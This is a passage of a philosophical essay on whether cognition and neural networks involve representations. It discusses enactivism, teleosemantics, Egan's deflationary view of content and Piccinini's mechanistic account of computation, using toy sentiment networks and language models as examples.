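Steiner (2014), in *Enacting anti-representationalism*, notes that "cognition is not representational" may mean only that perceiving and thinking are not cut off from action, or that they don't rely on detailed, symbolic descriptions of the world. Most enactivists accept both claims, but so do many people who believe in representations, since a representation can be rough and useful for only one task. Representationalism as such conflicts only with the stronger claim that cognition involves no physical structures with content.

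Varela, Thompson and Rosch wrote that representations "no longer play a central role", which suggests that representations still play some role. They mainly objected to the idea that the world has all its features before anyone perceives it, and that the mind's job is to copy them. As Steiner points out, one can give up that idea and keep representations. Thompson has since expressed sympathy for the emulators that Grush describes, and Alva Noë, another leading enactivist, has also accepted some representations in vision.

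Varela had made a more sweeping argument with the biologist Humberto Maturana in 1987. A scientist studying a frog can observe both its brain and a fly, and match states of one with states of the other. The frog's nervous system has no such outside view and only changes in response to whatever affects it. Maturana and Varela concluded that talk of representations helps observers communicate but does not describe how the nervous system works. A similar argument could be made about probes, since the researcher who trains one matches the network's activations with labels that the network does not have. But a relation that only an observer can discover may still exist without the observer, just as hearts pumped blood long before anyone studied both and learned that they did.

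The philosopher Anthony Chemero defends a related approach called radical embodied cognitive science. In a passage that Steiner quotes, he advises researchers to produce convincing explanations that don't appeal to representations, rather than argue that cognitive systems lack them. His position could still hold if brains were found to contain representations, provided that explanations without them turned out to be more useful.

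Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend radical enactivism, the view that no content exists in basic cognition, such as reaching for a cup or following someone's gaze. They accept that people who have learned a language can have thoughts with content.

### From covariation to content

The argument for radical enactivism, which Hutto and Myin summarise in *Evolving Enactivism*, goes roughly as follows:

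1. A state has content only if it represents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate.
2. Covariation with something in the world does not give a state conditions of truth or accuracy, and neither does a similarity of structure.
3. Biological functions give a state standards of success, but these are not standards of truth.
4. Naturalistic theories of content have nothing else to offer for creatures without language.
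5. We can fully explain what such creatures do without giving their states content.
6. So basic cognition has no content.

The second premise is widely accepted. The number of rings in a tree's trunk covaries with the tree's age, but if a drought year leaves no ring, the missing ring is not a false statement about the tree's age. Miłkowski (2015) adds in *The Hard Problem of Content* that covariation is symmetric. The tree's age also covaries with its rings, but nobody thinks that the age represents the rings.

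The third premise is more controversial. When a frog strikes at a pellet, it fails by the standard that natural selection set, because it gets no meal. Hutto and Myin accept this, and they also accept that the frog's behaviour is directed at flies. They call this basic directedness Ur-intentionality. But they deny that the frog represents its target as a fly, a dark dot or food. Similarly, a dart player who aims at the bullseye and misses has failed without making a false statement.

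Even if the first four premises are true, they show only that nobody has yet explained how basic cognition could have content. Steiner objects that past failures to explain something don't show that it can't be explained. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise.

### The teleosemantic reply

Teleosemantic theories, such as Dretske's and Millikan's, derive content from functions. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, argue that Millikan's version does supply truth conditions. In one of their examples, a honeybee that has found food dances in the hive, and the form of the dance varies with the food's location. Other bees fly where the dance directs them. Evolution shaped the dancing and the following together, so the dance has the function of guiding bees to food, and it can normally do this only if the food is in the corresponding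 place. The dance's content is that food is in that place, so the dance is false if the food is somewhere else.

Mann and Pain stress that this account does not derive content from covariation. The mapping from dances to places gives each dance its own correctness condition, whereas a correlation is a fact about many dances taken together.

Hutto and Myin also expect a state with content to present its object in a particular way, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet differently. They argue that natural selection cannot supply this, since catching a fly and catching a small dark edible thing have the same effect on a frog's survival. Mann and Pain reply that this is a separate demand, and that Millikan's theory need not meet it because she explains such differences in another way.

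Hutto and Myin answer that "biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy". They grant that correspondences between an organism's states and its environment help to explain its success, but see no reason to add that the states have content. Their view is very close to Ramsey's point that a firing pin can malfunction without being false, but they apply the point more widely, since they don't think structural similarity is enough for content either.

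The answer is less convincing for bees than for firing pins. Suppose a dance sends bees to a field with no food. To explain why they went there, we have to mention the place the dance corresponds to. Once Hutto and Myin accept the mapping and its role in the bees' failure, they have accepted most of what teleosemanticists mean by inaccuracy. *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a critical blog post, says their proposal sounds like reinterpreting representations as contentless signs and asks whether we may call these "schmepresentations".

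Denying that perception can be accurate or inaccurate also makes it hard to distinguish accurate perception from illusion, as Roberts (2013) observes in *Radicalizing Enactivism*, a review of Hutto and Myin's earlier book of that name. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows that it is straight and would never say otherwise. The natural explanation is that vision misrepresents the stick, but a perception without content cannot misrepresent anything.

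### The bird that practises from memory

In the comments on Hutto and Myin's post, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson raised a case that is a good test of the fifth premise. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go for months without singing. When it starts, it sings badly, but its song gradually comes to match the adult's. A deafened bird never learns the song. Thomson concludes that the bird's brain stores a representation of the adult's song and compares the bird's own attempts with it.

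Myin replied that the adult's song changes the young bird's brain, and that these changes later affect how the bird learns to sing. In his view, describing the altered connections between neurons as stored information adds nothing to the explanation.

Myin is right that there must be a complete causal story. But the bird's brain retains an effect of the adult's song and uses it as a standard for correcting the bird's singing, and we can predict which attempts the bird will change by comparing each one with that song. This is a better reason to posit a representation than covariation alone, as it is for a network that corrects its own errors, although it may not satisfy Ramsey.

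### Representation-hungry tasks

In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that anti-representationalists had neglected cases like that of the young bird, which practises when the adult's song is no longer there. The anti-representationalists' favourite examples, such as insect-like robots, respond to signals they are receiving at the time. Clark and Toribio accepted that these systems may need no representations, but described other tasks as "representation-hungry". These tasks involve things that are absent and send no usable signal, or things that are abstract in the sense that no common signal identifies them. Tomorrow's coffee is absent, as is anything we imagine would have happened if we had acted differently. The pope's belongings are abstract in this sense, because a ring, a robe and a staff look nothing alike.

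In one of Clark and Toribio's examples, high-ranking female macaques often side in fights with monkeys that have groomed them, so fighting those monkeys is risky. Other macaques avoid them long after the grooming has ended, which suggests that macaques remember the grooming and represent each other's rank. Clark and Toribio said that nobody had yet explained this without representations, so it was too early to conclude that cognition in general works without them. They did not say that such an explanation was impossible.

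Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, tries to show that the challenge rests on a false assumption. When something is absent, the environment may still contain the information that a person or animal needs to deal with it. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at an airport some 60 kilometres from Milan's cathedral on her first visit to the city. She can't see the cathedral and hasn't learned the way, but she can find it using signs, maps, her phone and directions from passers-by. Bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make, and some wasps leave chemical marks where they have already searched. Among the macaques, allies tend to stay near each other and dominance is often visible, so a monkey might learn whom to avoid by simple association.

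Facchin also argues that representationalists must regard the challenge as already met. On their theories, the image on the retina is ambiguous, because a ball casts the same image as one twice as large and twice as far away. Ordinary seeing therefore involves abstract targets and is representation-hungry. But Clark and Toribio accept that simple robots coordinate sensing and movement without representations, so they must accept that anti-representationalists have explained some representation-hungry tasks.

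Neither argument removes the challenge. Clark and Toribio objected to the claim that no cognition needs representations, and their objection requires only some cases in which the environment lacks the necessary information. Facchin sets dreaming aside as exceptional and says he is not trying to prove anti-representationalism. But anyone who holds that cognition never involves representations has to explain the exceptions too. The robots are also limited evidence about vision, because a robot may need only a cue reliable enough for its task, such as contact with a wall, and may never have to judge the sizes and distances of unfamiliar objects.

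Facchin is more convincing when he argues that an abstract task does not by itself require internal representations. In 1988 Gorman and Sejnowski trained networks to distinguish rocks from mines by their sonar echoes, although no single feature of an echo marks the difference. Facchin points out that even a network with no hidden units did this with high accuracy. If representations in a network are patterns of hidden activity, this one had none. The toy sentiment network doesn't need its hidden unit either, since sigmoid(2p - 2n) gives the same output without first computing h.

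Language models almost always face representation-hungry tasks. A model that names Poland's capital receives no signal from Poland, and the question doesn't contain the answer. If the model can search the web, it is in Benedetta's position. Otherwise, the answer has to come from its weights, and an enactivist could describe those weights the way Myin describes the bird's altered connections.

### Are language models agents?

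Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, examine how language models work and ask whether they are agents under embodied theories of mind. They conclude that the models fail two conditions for autonomous agency and partly fail another.

- **Individuality:** an agent is the product of its own activity, as a living cell is when it makes and repairs its own membrane. A language model doesn't produce itself, and its activity doesn't even affect it directly.
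- **Normativity:** an agent generates its own norms or goals. A language model doesn't.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** an agent starts and sustains its interaction with its environment, and a language model does this only in part.

Systems that keep working and take actions between a user's messages come closer to meeting the last condition, but no closer to meeting the other two. Barandiaran and Almendros nevertheless reject the view that language models are merely statistical processors, because they think it hides how powerful the models are. They call a chatbot a "library-that-talks", which can carry on a real conversation with a person without having purposes of its own.

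Enactivists would presumably also deny that such a system engages in sense-making, their term for how things come to matter to an organism because they affect its survival. Sugar matters to a bacterium that needs it for food, but nothing in a film review affects the survival of the network that classifies it.

None of this settles whether a model's internal states have content. Hutto and Myin hold that basic minds can act in the world without content. Conversely, the books in a library have content but are not agents. Books depend on readers, however, and Ramsey is asking about states that represent without a reader outside the system.

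An enactivist who infers a lack of content from a lack of agency needs a further premise, such as the claim that a state can have a function only in a system with norms of its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reject this premise, since they think training can give a model's states functions even though people choose what to reward. It also seems too strong as a claim about functions in general, because a thermostat's metal strip has the function of responding to temperature even though the thermostat has no goals of its own.

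### Content from public language

Hutto and Myin's positive account of content seems more favourable to language models, because on that account content arises through special social and cultural practices, above all those of language. Language models could not have content if it required a biological history, but they do learn from an enormous record of people making claims, disputing them and correcting them. Developers then train chatbots further on people's judgements of their answers, and users treat those answers as true or false.

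But learning from the products of a practice may not be the same as taking part in it. Hutto and Myin quote the philosopher Huw Price's description of language users as people who "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves". A child who says it is raining learns to check, to give reasons and to take the statement back if it was wrong. A chatbot can also withdraw a statement when someone shows it is false. The disagreement would be over whether the chatbot accepts a standard of truth in doing so or only produces the words that usually follow a correction.

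Another part of the account counts more clearly against language models. If learning a language required thoughts with content, content could not first come from language. Hutto and Myin avoid this circle by holding that children begin with contentless abilities to engage with things around them, and then learn to speak. They say these abilities may be necessary for acquiring thoughts with content. A model trained only on text has no comparable abilities to start from, though the objection would be weaker for a model that also controlled a robot.

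The account is hard to apply more precisely because, according to critics, it is incomplete even for people. Roberts objects that Hutto and Myin say comparatively little about how language supports content, given how much they demand of other theories. Miłkowski accuses them of a double standard. He argues that we have no complete naturalistic account of truth for sentences either, so if they may assume that sentences can be true, others may assume the same of mental states. Hutto and Myin reply that they can draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences that their rivals leave out. These sciences may well help them, but they would have to say which features of the practice create content before anyone could check whether a chatbot's training supplies them.

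Even if a chatbot's statements had content, this would not support the claim that its activations do. Elsewhere in *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin extend the denial of content to neural activity "across the board", and see no reason to think that brains or their parts send or receive any. On this view, a person can truly say that Canberra is the capital of Australia although no activity in their brain has that content, and the same could hold for a chatbot. Likewise, an illegal move by Othello-GPT would break a rule that people maintain, but researchers who flip a piece in its activations would be changing one of the causes of its next move without making anything inside it false.

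## Content as an explanatory gloss

Enactivists doubt that anything in nature gives a brain state its content, and they conclude that much of cognition has none. The deflationist Frances Egan shares much of the doubt but thinks scientists can go on describing brain states as representations. Summarising her 2025 book, Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, makes three claims:

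- A state can count as a representation without any special relation between it and what it represents.
- The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
- People always ascribe content to a state for some practical purpose.

She calls such an ascription a gloss, an informal description that accompanies a theory without belonging to it.

Vehicles do belong to the theory. Egan explains this in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* with the example of a system that adds. One mapping groups its physical states into vehicles, ignoring differences that don't matter. Another mapping assigns numbers to the vehicles. If the states assigned 2 and 3 cause the state assigned 5, and the same holds for other sums, the system adds. The vehicles are as real as genes, which biologists also identify by what they do, ignoring some of their chemistry.

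### Mathematical and cognitive content

Egan's main example comes from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. In this theory, an early stage of vision blurs the image slightly to remove noise, then finds where the brightness changes sharply. The mathematical name for this operation is the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian blurs the image, and the Laplacian compares each point with its neighbours.

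Suppose a row of points has these brightness values after blurring: 2, 2, 2, 4, 8, 10, 10, 10. For each point except the two at the ends, the comparison adds the values on either side and subtracts twice the point's own value. The results are 0, 2, 2, -2, -2, 0. They change sign between the fourth and fifth points, where the brightness jumps from 4 to 8. Marr called such a place a zero-crossing, and his theory uses zero-crossings to detect edges.

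Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* distinguishes two kinds of content that a filter in the visual system has. Its mathematical content is the numbers it takes in and gives out. Its cognitive content is what vision scientists say it represents, such as light or edges. The same filter in the auditory system would compute the same function and so have the same mathematical content, but nobody would say it represented edges.

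The toy sentiment network works the same way. The mathematical content of h is the number p - n. If we connected the unit to the door of an initially empty shop, so that p counted people coming in and n counted people going out, it would still subtract n from p, but we would then say that h represented the number of customers in the shop.

To explain why the filter helps us see, we need to know both what it computes and a fact about our surroundings. Sharp changes in brightness that show up at several scales usually occur at an object's boundary, a change of surface or a change in the lighting. Egan includes such facts in what she calls the theory proper, along with the function, the steps that compute it and the structures involved. She argues that these are enough to explain the filter's success, and that "it represents edges" is a gloss on them.

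To show how much the gloss depends on its audience, she imagines a visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps its owners see. A publisher who wants one textbook for both planets has to say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. The book sells badly on Earth because readers need an appendix to learn how edgedows relate to their own eyesight.

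Error also depends on the gloss. In dim light, the filter may perform the same calculation as usual but respond to a shadow as it normally would to an edge. We call the result a misrepresentation because we want to explain how people see objects, and this time the calculation did not help them do so.

### The comparison with temperature

Egan compares ascribing content with measuring. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi 2026) explains that when we say an object is at 20°C, we place its temperature on a numerical scale without attributing a numerical property to the object. The scale works because relations among the numbers match relations among temperatures. But temperatures need not have every property that numbers have. For example, 20 is twice 10, but a room at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C. Similarly, Egan thinks we can use the sentence "it is raining"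 to specify someone's belief without assuming that the belief is built like a sentence.

Orlandi objects that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit seems more arbitrary than the choice of which belief to ascribe to someone. This is a real weakness in the comparison. No formula can convert the balance of words in a review into the reviewer's opinion the way one converts Celsius into Fahrenheit, because reviews with the same balance can express different opinions.

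*Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) raises another, less successful objection, about Hilary Putnam's thought experiment in which physically identical people live on two planets, one with water and the other with a chemically different lookalike, twater. Egan said that "water" and "twater" could pick out the same inner state in both people, just as 212 and 100 pick out the same temperature on two scales. The review answers that 212°F and 100°C are the same property, whereas water and twater are different substances. But in her comparison the substances correspond to the numbers, which also differ, and the inner state corresponds to the temperature, which stays the same.

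### The argument from indeterminacy

Egan's argument that no natural relation fixes content rests largely on examples of animals that catch insects. Certain cells in a toad's brain help it catch prey. Orlandi reports that the philosopher Karen Neander takes these cells to represent a moving worm-like thing, while Nicholas Shea takes them to represent a nutritious flying object. Egan thinks both descriptions are defensible, since the first suits an explanation of how the toad's visual mechanism works now and the second suits an explanation of how it evolved.

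Her argument has roughly this form:

1. A state's causes, its evolutionary function and its similarities to other things each leave several candidates for its content.
2. Scientists nevertheless ascribe a particular content.
3. They choose it partly according to what they want to explain.
4. So natural relations alone do not fix the content that scientists ascribe, and the ascription is a gloss.

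The unit h presents the same choice:

| What someone wants to explain | Suitable content for h |
|---|---|
| How the network gets from a text to a verdict | The balance of positive and negative words |
| Why a film studio can use the verdicts to find out what people thought | The reviewer's sentiment |
| Why training gave h its influence on the output | The label attached to the review |

For a single review, some of these contents can be true and others false. Suppose a labeller mistakenly marks a sincerely favourable review as unfavourable, and h = 1. The contents about the words and the sentiment are then true, but the one about the label is false. The network does the same arithmetic whichever content we assign to h.

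### Can an imprecise content be real?

Orlandi, agreeing with Ramsey, replies that our inability to say exactly what the toad's cells represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. Nobody can say exactly where a mountain ends either, but mountains don't depend on our interests.

Egan holds that objective constraints limit which contents scientists can ascribe. They can say that a system represents stock prices, for example, only if its states track the market. A realist could use the same constraints and say that the toad's cells have an imprecise content, covering both the worm-like thing and the food. If an electrode made the cells fire with nothing in front of the toad, the state would be false on either reading. But if an experimenter moved a strip of cardboard past the toad, the cardboard would be worm-like but not food, and the imprecise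 content would not settle whether the toad had made a mistake. Realism can therefore survive the argument from indeterminacy, but it leaves undecided many of the errors that a theory of content is supposed to explain.

Orlandi also rightly denies that a state has no real meaning here just because the same kind of state could have meant something else. An aneroid barometer, for example, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. But this example doesn't settle the toad's case, because people decide what to use a barometer for. Orlandi appeals instead to what states are designed to represent within their system, which brings back the question of whether evolution designed the toad's cells to detect worm-like things or food.

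Shea tries to determine a state's content without relying on the researcher's interests. On his theory, content comes from the correlations and structural correspondences that figure in a certain kind of causal explanation of the system's behaviour. He points out that every science relies on causal explanation, so content would be no more relative to our interests than other scientific properties. Egan objects that there are too many such relations, and that Shea's way of choosing between them already reflects an interest.

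### Face cells and the theory proper

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards and argues that content sometimes meets them. His example is Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of cells in macaque brains that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao described each face with a list of 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture and colour. A second list of 50 numbers described what each cell responded to, and the cell's activity fitted the dot product of the two lists.

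Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that the mathematics doesn't distinguish the two groups, since both take dot products. The researchers distinguished them by what they encode, so content is part of the theory rather than a gloss on it.

A smaller example makes this doubtful. Imagine that two numbers describe a face, 2 for shape and 3 for appearance. A cell whose numbers are (1, 0) gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2, and a cell with (0, 1) gives 3. Both take a dot product, but they compute different functions, because one returns the first number and the other returns the second. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and says that we can't learn anything about face recognition from the numbers until we know which aspects of a face they stand for. He is right, but Egan already includes reliable connections between cells and the environment in the theory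 proper. The face cells show that the theory needs facts about faces, but not that it also needs the cells to be true or false of faces.

Heemskerk's stronger point is that the system itself limits which contents are plausible. A researcher with good equipment may be able to decode more from a cell than the rest of the brain can, so he allows a state to represent only what the system can detect and what later stages can decode. He also wants researchers to define contents as precisely as they define other things they test. In Chang and Tsao's study, "shape" meant particular combinations of landmarks on a face, so he counts it as content. They gave no such definition of "face", so he treats the claim that the cells represent faces as a gloss. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from about 200 cells, but whether the macaque's brain decodes those cells in the same way needs further testing.

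These limits make the content depend less on a researcher's purposes. In the toy network, the output stage receives only the number p - n, which is a reason to treat word balance rather than sentiment as the content of h. The drawback is that h then almost never misrepresents anything.

### Finding the vehicles

In a 2026 symposium on Egan's book, Mace and Roskies argue that she can't separate vehicles from content so neatly. Neuroscientists look for activity that varies with something they have chosen, such as a feature of the stimulus, and provisionally take the activity to represent it. They then revise the vehicle, its content and its supposed function together. They may start with one cell's firing rate and end up with the timing of its spikes or the activity of a whole population. If content guides every step, Mace and Roskies see no good reason to leave it out of the theory.

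In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the feature of the stimulus helps determine which content a scientist will ascribe, but is not itself content. The feature's causal relation to the vehicle is part of the theory. Provisional content is a placeholder that helps researchers find the vehicle, and they can revise that content once they know what the vehicle does.

This explains how a gloss could help researchers discover something real, just as a detective may find a burglar by following a false theory of the motive. But researchers' purposes can also affect where they draw a vehicle's boundaries. In the language models Du and colleagues studied, a sentiment direction accounted for only part of the difference between positive and negative versions of a text. Someone who wants to flip verdicts might count that direction as the whole vehicle, while someone who wants to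 explain the model's choice of tone might include more.

Egan can say that researchers are choosing between structures that are real whichever one they choose. Ramsey could then say the same about the relations that fix content. So the fact that researchers choose a content is by itself a poor reason to call it a gloss. A better reason in Egan's reply is that scientists want their theories to hold in environments where a particular gloss would not apply. The account of how Visua works is correct on both planets, but "it represents edges" is useful on only one.

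### Is mathematical content any more secure?

Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, uses the argument from indeterminacy against Egan's own theory. A device that adds numbers from 1 to 9 produces 16 when given 7 and 9. We could also interpret its states as American presidents in order of office, so that Jackson and Harrison produce Lincoln, and nothing in the device favours the numerical interpretation.

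Egan dismisses such interpretations because they don't help explain anything. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a device with two interpretations that each help explain something. An electronic gate gives a high voltage when at least one of its two inputs is high. It computes OR if high voltage means "true", and AND if low voltage does. Shagrir imagines connecting the gate to pressure sensors and a mechanical arm in two ways. In one, pressure on either sensor moves the arm, and OR explains the movement. In the other, the arm moves only if both sensors detect pressure, and AND explains it. He concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes.

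In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that causal facts determine how the arm moves. Once we know how the gate responds to each voltage and which voltages it receives, we can explain the movements without saying what anything represents. This is a convincing account of the arm, but it suggests that "OR" and "AND" are also convenient descriptions of what causes it to move. Egan may accept this, since she writes in her précis that there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors", and that all ascriptions of content have a pragmatic reason. Facchin takes her to hold that mathematical contents really exist inside the system. If they too are only a way of describing its causal organisation, his argument is weaker against her, but it becomes harder to see why we should call them content.

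Facchin also argues that mathematical content sometimes fails to explain what networks do. An image classifier may label a picture correctly and then confidently mislabel a copy that people can't tell apart from the original, sometimes after a change to one pixel. Researchers knew what function such networks compute, yet these mistakes surprised them and still needed explaining. Facchin thinks the explanation has to mention what the networks represent in the world.

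The surprise is weak evidence for that. Someone can know every weight in a network and understand very little about what it does, just as someone can know the rules of chess without seeing a forced mate. An explanation might also cite regularities in images that affect the network but people don't notice. Egan could include those regularities in the theory proper, as she includes the fact that sharp changes in brightness tend to occur at object boundaries.

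### What a gloss explains

Hutto and Myin's *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that deflating the notion of representation removes the main reason for positing representations. They say that if content explains nothing, deflationism supports their own view that some cognition has no content.

They seem to be right about what happens inside the system. Egan rejects Ramsey's requirement that a state's content explain its role in processing. She thinks this gets the order of explanation backwards, since content only summarises the state's causes and effects. Calling the frog's state "fly" highlights what normally triggers it, while calling it "food" highlights what the frog gains. On her view, a representational vehicle differs from a mere causal relay because researchers assign it a content when they explain a cognitive capacity. Ramsey wanted to know what the state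 itself does that makes it a representation, so by his standard she has conceded that it is a relay.

She replies that any successful explanation of representation will seem to make it disappear. Biochemistry explains life through chemical processes, without a vital force, and nobody should reject it for that reason. But this reply defends a theory without content, and Hutto and Myin could accept it.

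The remaining disagreement is about what the gloss does for researchers, who set out to explain abilities that we already describe in terms of content, such as knowing where an object is. The gloss connects the mathematics with those abilities. It can also guide research before there is a theory. Marr, for example, named a structure EDGE to indicate its future role. These are good reasons to keep using the language of content, but they don't support the claim that content causes anything in the brain.

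Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, warns against extending this result to people's thoughts. If scientific explanations admit only causal relations from the start, the absence of meaning from them does not show that meaning is unreal. One can therefore treat "this neuron represents an edge" as a gloss and still take "she believes that it is raining" at face value.

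### Neither fiction nor the intentional stance

Egan's account differs from fictionalism, though the two can sound alike. Fictionalism treats talk of mental representations as a useful fiction, but she thinks vehicles have effects, which fictional objects can't. A fictionalist might say that the toy network behaves as if it contained a representation of sentiment. Egan would say that it contains h, which affects the output, and that "sentiment" is a way of describing h.

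In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff argues that Egan is still too much of a realist. He says that computational models are idealised too, and that she confuses the model with the system it describes. It is hard to know how much of a computational model of a brain to take literally. There is less doubt about the toy network, because it actually subtracts one number from another.

Dennett's intentional stance also differs from Egan's view. We take this stance towards a system when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, we might predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. For Dennett, a system that we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs, whether or not each belief corresponds to a separate state inside it. Egan requires such states. She says that many Bayesian models of perception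 do not yet posit representations, because they describe how an ideal reasoner would estimate shapes or distances without specifying any internal structures that do the estimating.

Someone could take the intentional stance toward the toy network from its verdicts alone and say that it "thinks" a review is favourable. This would work just as well if the network had no h and computed sigmoid(2p - 2n) directly. On Egan's account, researchers would have to find some state inside the network before they could call anything a representation of the review.

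### Theory and gloss in a feature label

When researchers call something in a network "the positive-sentiment feature", they combine several claims. For the unit that Radford and colleagues found, Egan's distinction would divide them as follows:

| Part of the label | What it covers for this unit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | One particular unit out of 4,096 | Theory |
| Function | How the weights and earlier activations set its value | Theory |
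| Relation to the input | Its values separate favourable from unfavourable film reviews | Theory |
| Effects | Holding it at 1 makes the network write positive reviews | Theory |
| Content | It means that the review is favourable, and can be wrong | Gloss |

The word "sentiment" belongs partly to the theory, because it leads us to expect particular responses and effects. If one researcher labels a unit "sentiment" and another labels it "positive words", they may disagree about how it will respond to praise that contains no positive words. Testing the unit on such praise may show that one of the labels is wrong.

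Two researchers might agree about every text that activates a unit and about everything the unit does, but disagree about whether its response to a sarcastic review is a mistake. Testing more texts wouldn't settle the disagreement, because they already agree on all the responses. On Egan's account, whether the response is a mistake depends on whether they want to explain how the network processes words or how well it judges opinions.

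## Computation without representation

People who doubt that the toy sentiment network represents anything would still agree that it computes. But the received view in the philosophy of cognitive science was long that computation requires representation, because to compute is to manipulate symbols, and symbols stand for things. Jerry Fodor summed up this view as "no computation without representation." If this view is right, every network that computes, including this one, has representations, and Ramsey's challenge must have an answer even if nobody has found it yet.

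Piccinini (2015), in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, argues that it does not. A computer can alphabetize meaningless strings of letters. The sorting works because the voltage patterns inside the machine differ from one another in the right ways. One could object that these patterns still stand for letters, but the sorting would work equally well if nobody had ever used them for writing.

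### What makes a physical system compute

One way to define computation without representation is to say that a system computes whenever we can match its physical states with the steps of a computation. Piccinini objects that this makes almost everything a computer, because we can nearly always find a match if we are ingenious enough. John Searle's example is a wall that runs the word processor WordStar, because its molecules move in so many ways that some pattern among them fits the program.

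Piccinini's mechanistic account is stricter. *Review of Physical Computation* quotes his definition of a physical computation as the manipulation of "a medium-independent vehicle according to a rule", by a mechanism that has the function of doing this. An example is an electronic gate with two input wires and one output wire, each at either 0 or 5 volts, whose output is 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts.

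- **Mechanism:** the system has organised parts that each do something. The gate's parts are transistors, which block or pass current.
- **Function:** what the system does contributes to the goals of some organism. The gate helps the person who uses the computer, whereas a planet's orbit follows a rule without serving anyone's goals.
- **Vehicle:** a physical variable has values that can enter the system, change inside it and leave. In the gate this variable is voltage.
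- **Rule:** the output depends only on differences between portions of the vehicle. The gate has to respond differently to 0 and 5 volts, but an engineer could build a device that follows the same rule with high and low water pressure. A stomach also transforms what enters it, but it depends on the particular chemistry of food.

The last condition excludes Ramsey's firing pin. The pin's function is to strike the cartridge, and a voltage that followed the same rule would not fire the gun. The two switches that control a staircase light are closer to the gate. If the light is on only when their positions differ, the circuit follows a rule that we could easily implement in another medium. It arguably computes, though nobody thinks it represents anything.

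The boundary between systems that compute and systems that don't isn't sharp. In the comments on Piccinini's post, Eric Thomson asked whether simple enzymes would count as computing. Piccinini answered that some people think bacteria compute, and that on his account this is an empirical question.

Piccinini is nonetheless a realist about neural representations, and in the same post he says that most computations manipulate representations. He just separates the question of what a system computes from the question of what it represents. Another reason he does so is that if a process counted as a computation only when some mind interpreted it, a mind could not itself be a computation without a second mind to interpret it. Ramsey rules out inner readers for the same reason.

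### One gate, two functions

The best-known objection to Piccinini's account is that a single gate can compute either AND or OR. Shagrir raised the same objection against Egan. The table applies it to the gate just described.

| Input a | Input b | Output | Reading with high = 1 | Reading with high = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
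| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

On the first reading, the gate computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. On the second, it computes OR, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing about the gate favours either reading. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, reports that Sprevak therefore thinks a computation needs at least a minimal kind of content, because we have to know whether 5 volts represents 1 or 0 before we can say what the gate computes.

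Shagrir had already described a harder case, in which the gates respond to three levels of voltage. One gate gives a low output if both inputs are low, a high output if both are high, and a medium output otherwise. Suppose high stands for 1 and low for 0. If we count medium as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the gate computes AND. If we count medium as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the gate computes OR.

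The two readings differ over which physical states count as the same vehicle, as well as over what the vehicles represent. The first groups low with medium, and the second groups medium with high. This is awkward for Egan's view that vehicles are real and only their content depends on us.

### Describing the gate without AND or OR

Dewhurst accepts that nothing inside the gate makes it an AND gate rather than an OR gate, but denies that this matters, because we can describe the gate by what it does to voltages. A second gate, whose output is high when at least one input is high, could also serve as either AND or OR. But if we put both gates in one circuit and give each a low and a high input, the first returns low and the second returns high, so we can tell them apart without assigning 1 or 0 to anything. For Shagrir's gate, Dewhurst lists what happens for all three levels and regards the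 AND and OR readings as two ways of ignoring part of the list.

He also argues for keeping content out of the account of computation. Many philosophers hope to explain what a state represents partly by its role in a computation. That explanation would be circular if we had to know what the state represents before we could identify the computation.

Dewhurst acknowledges that the neutral description has drawbacks. It excludes logic from what a gate computes, though most people would consider logic the most basic part. It also implies that an adding circuit that distinguishes two voltage levels and one that distinguishes three are different computers, even if people use both to add the same numbers. Dewhurst replies that two systems can run the same algorithm without performing the same physical computation. But no two circuits are exactly alike, so he worries that perhaps no two systems ever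 perform the same computation. He suggests letting the relevant experts decide which differences count, such as differences in voltage but not in temperature.

A more abstract description avoids some of this. We could say the original gate gives one type of output only when both inputs are of that type, and the other type otherwise. This description applies whether the types are voltages or water pressures, and it distinguishes the gate from one that responds to whether its inputs differ. It doesn't distinguish the gate from Dewhurst's second gate when each is considered alone, but that seems acceptable, since an engineer could use either for AND. Shagrir's three-level gate is still a problem, because we have to decide how many types there are before we can state the rule.

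### What the output is for

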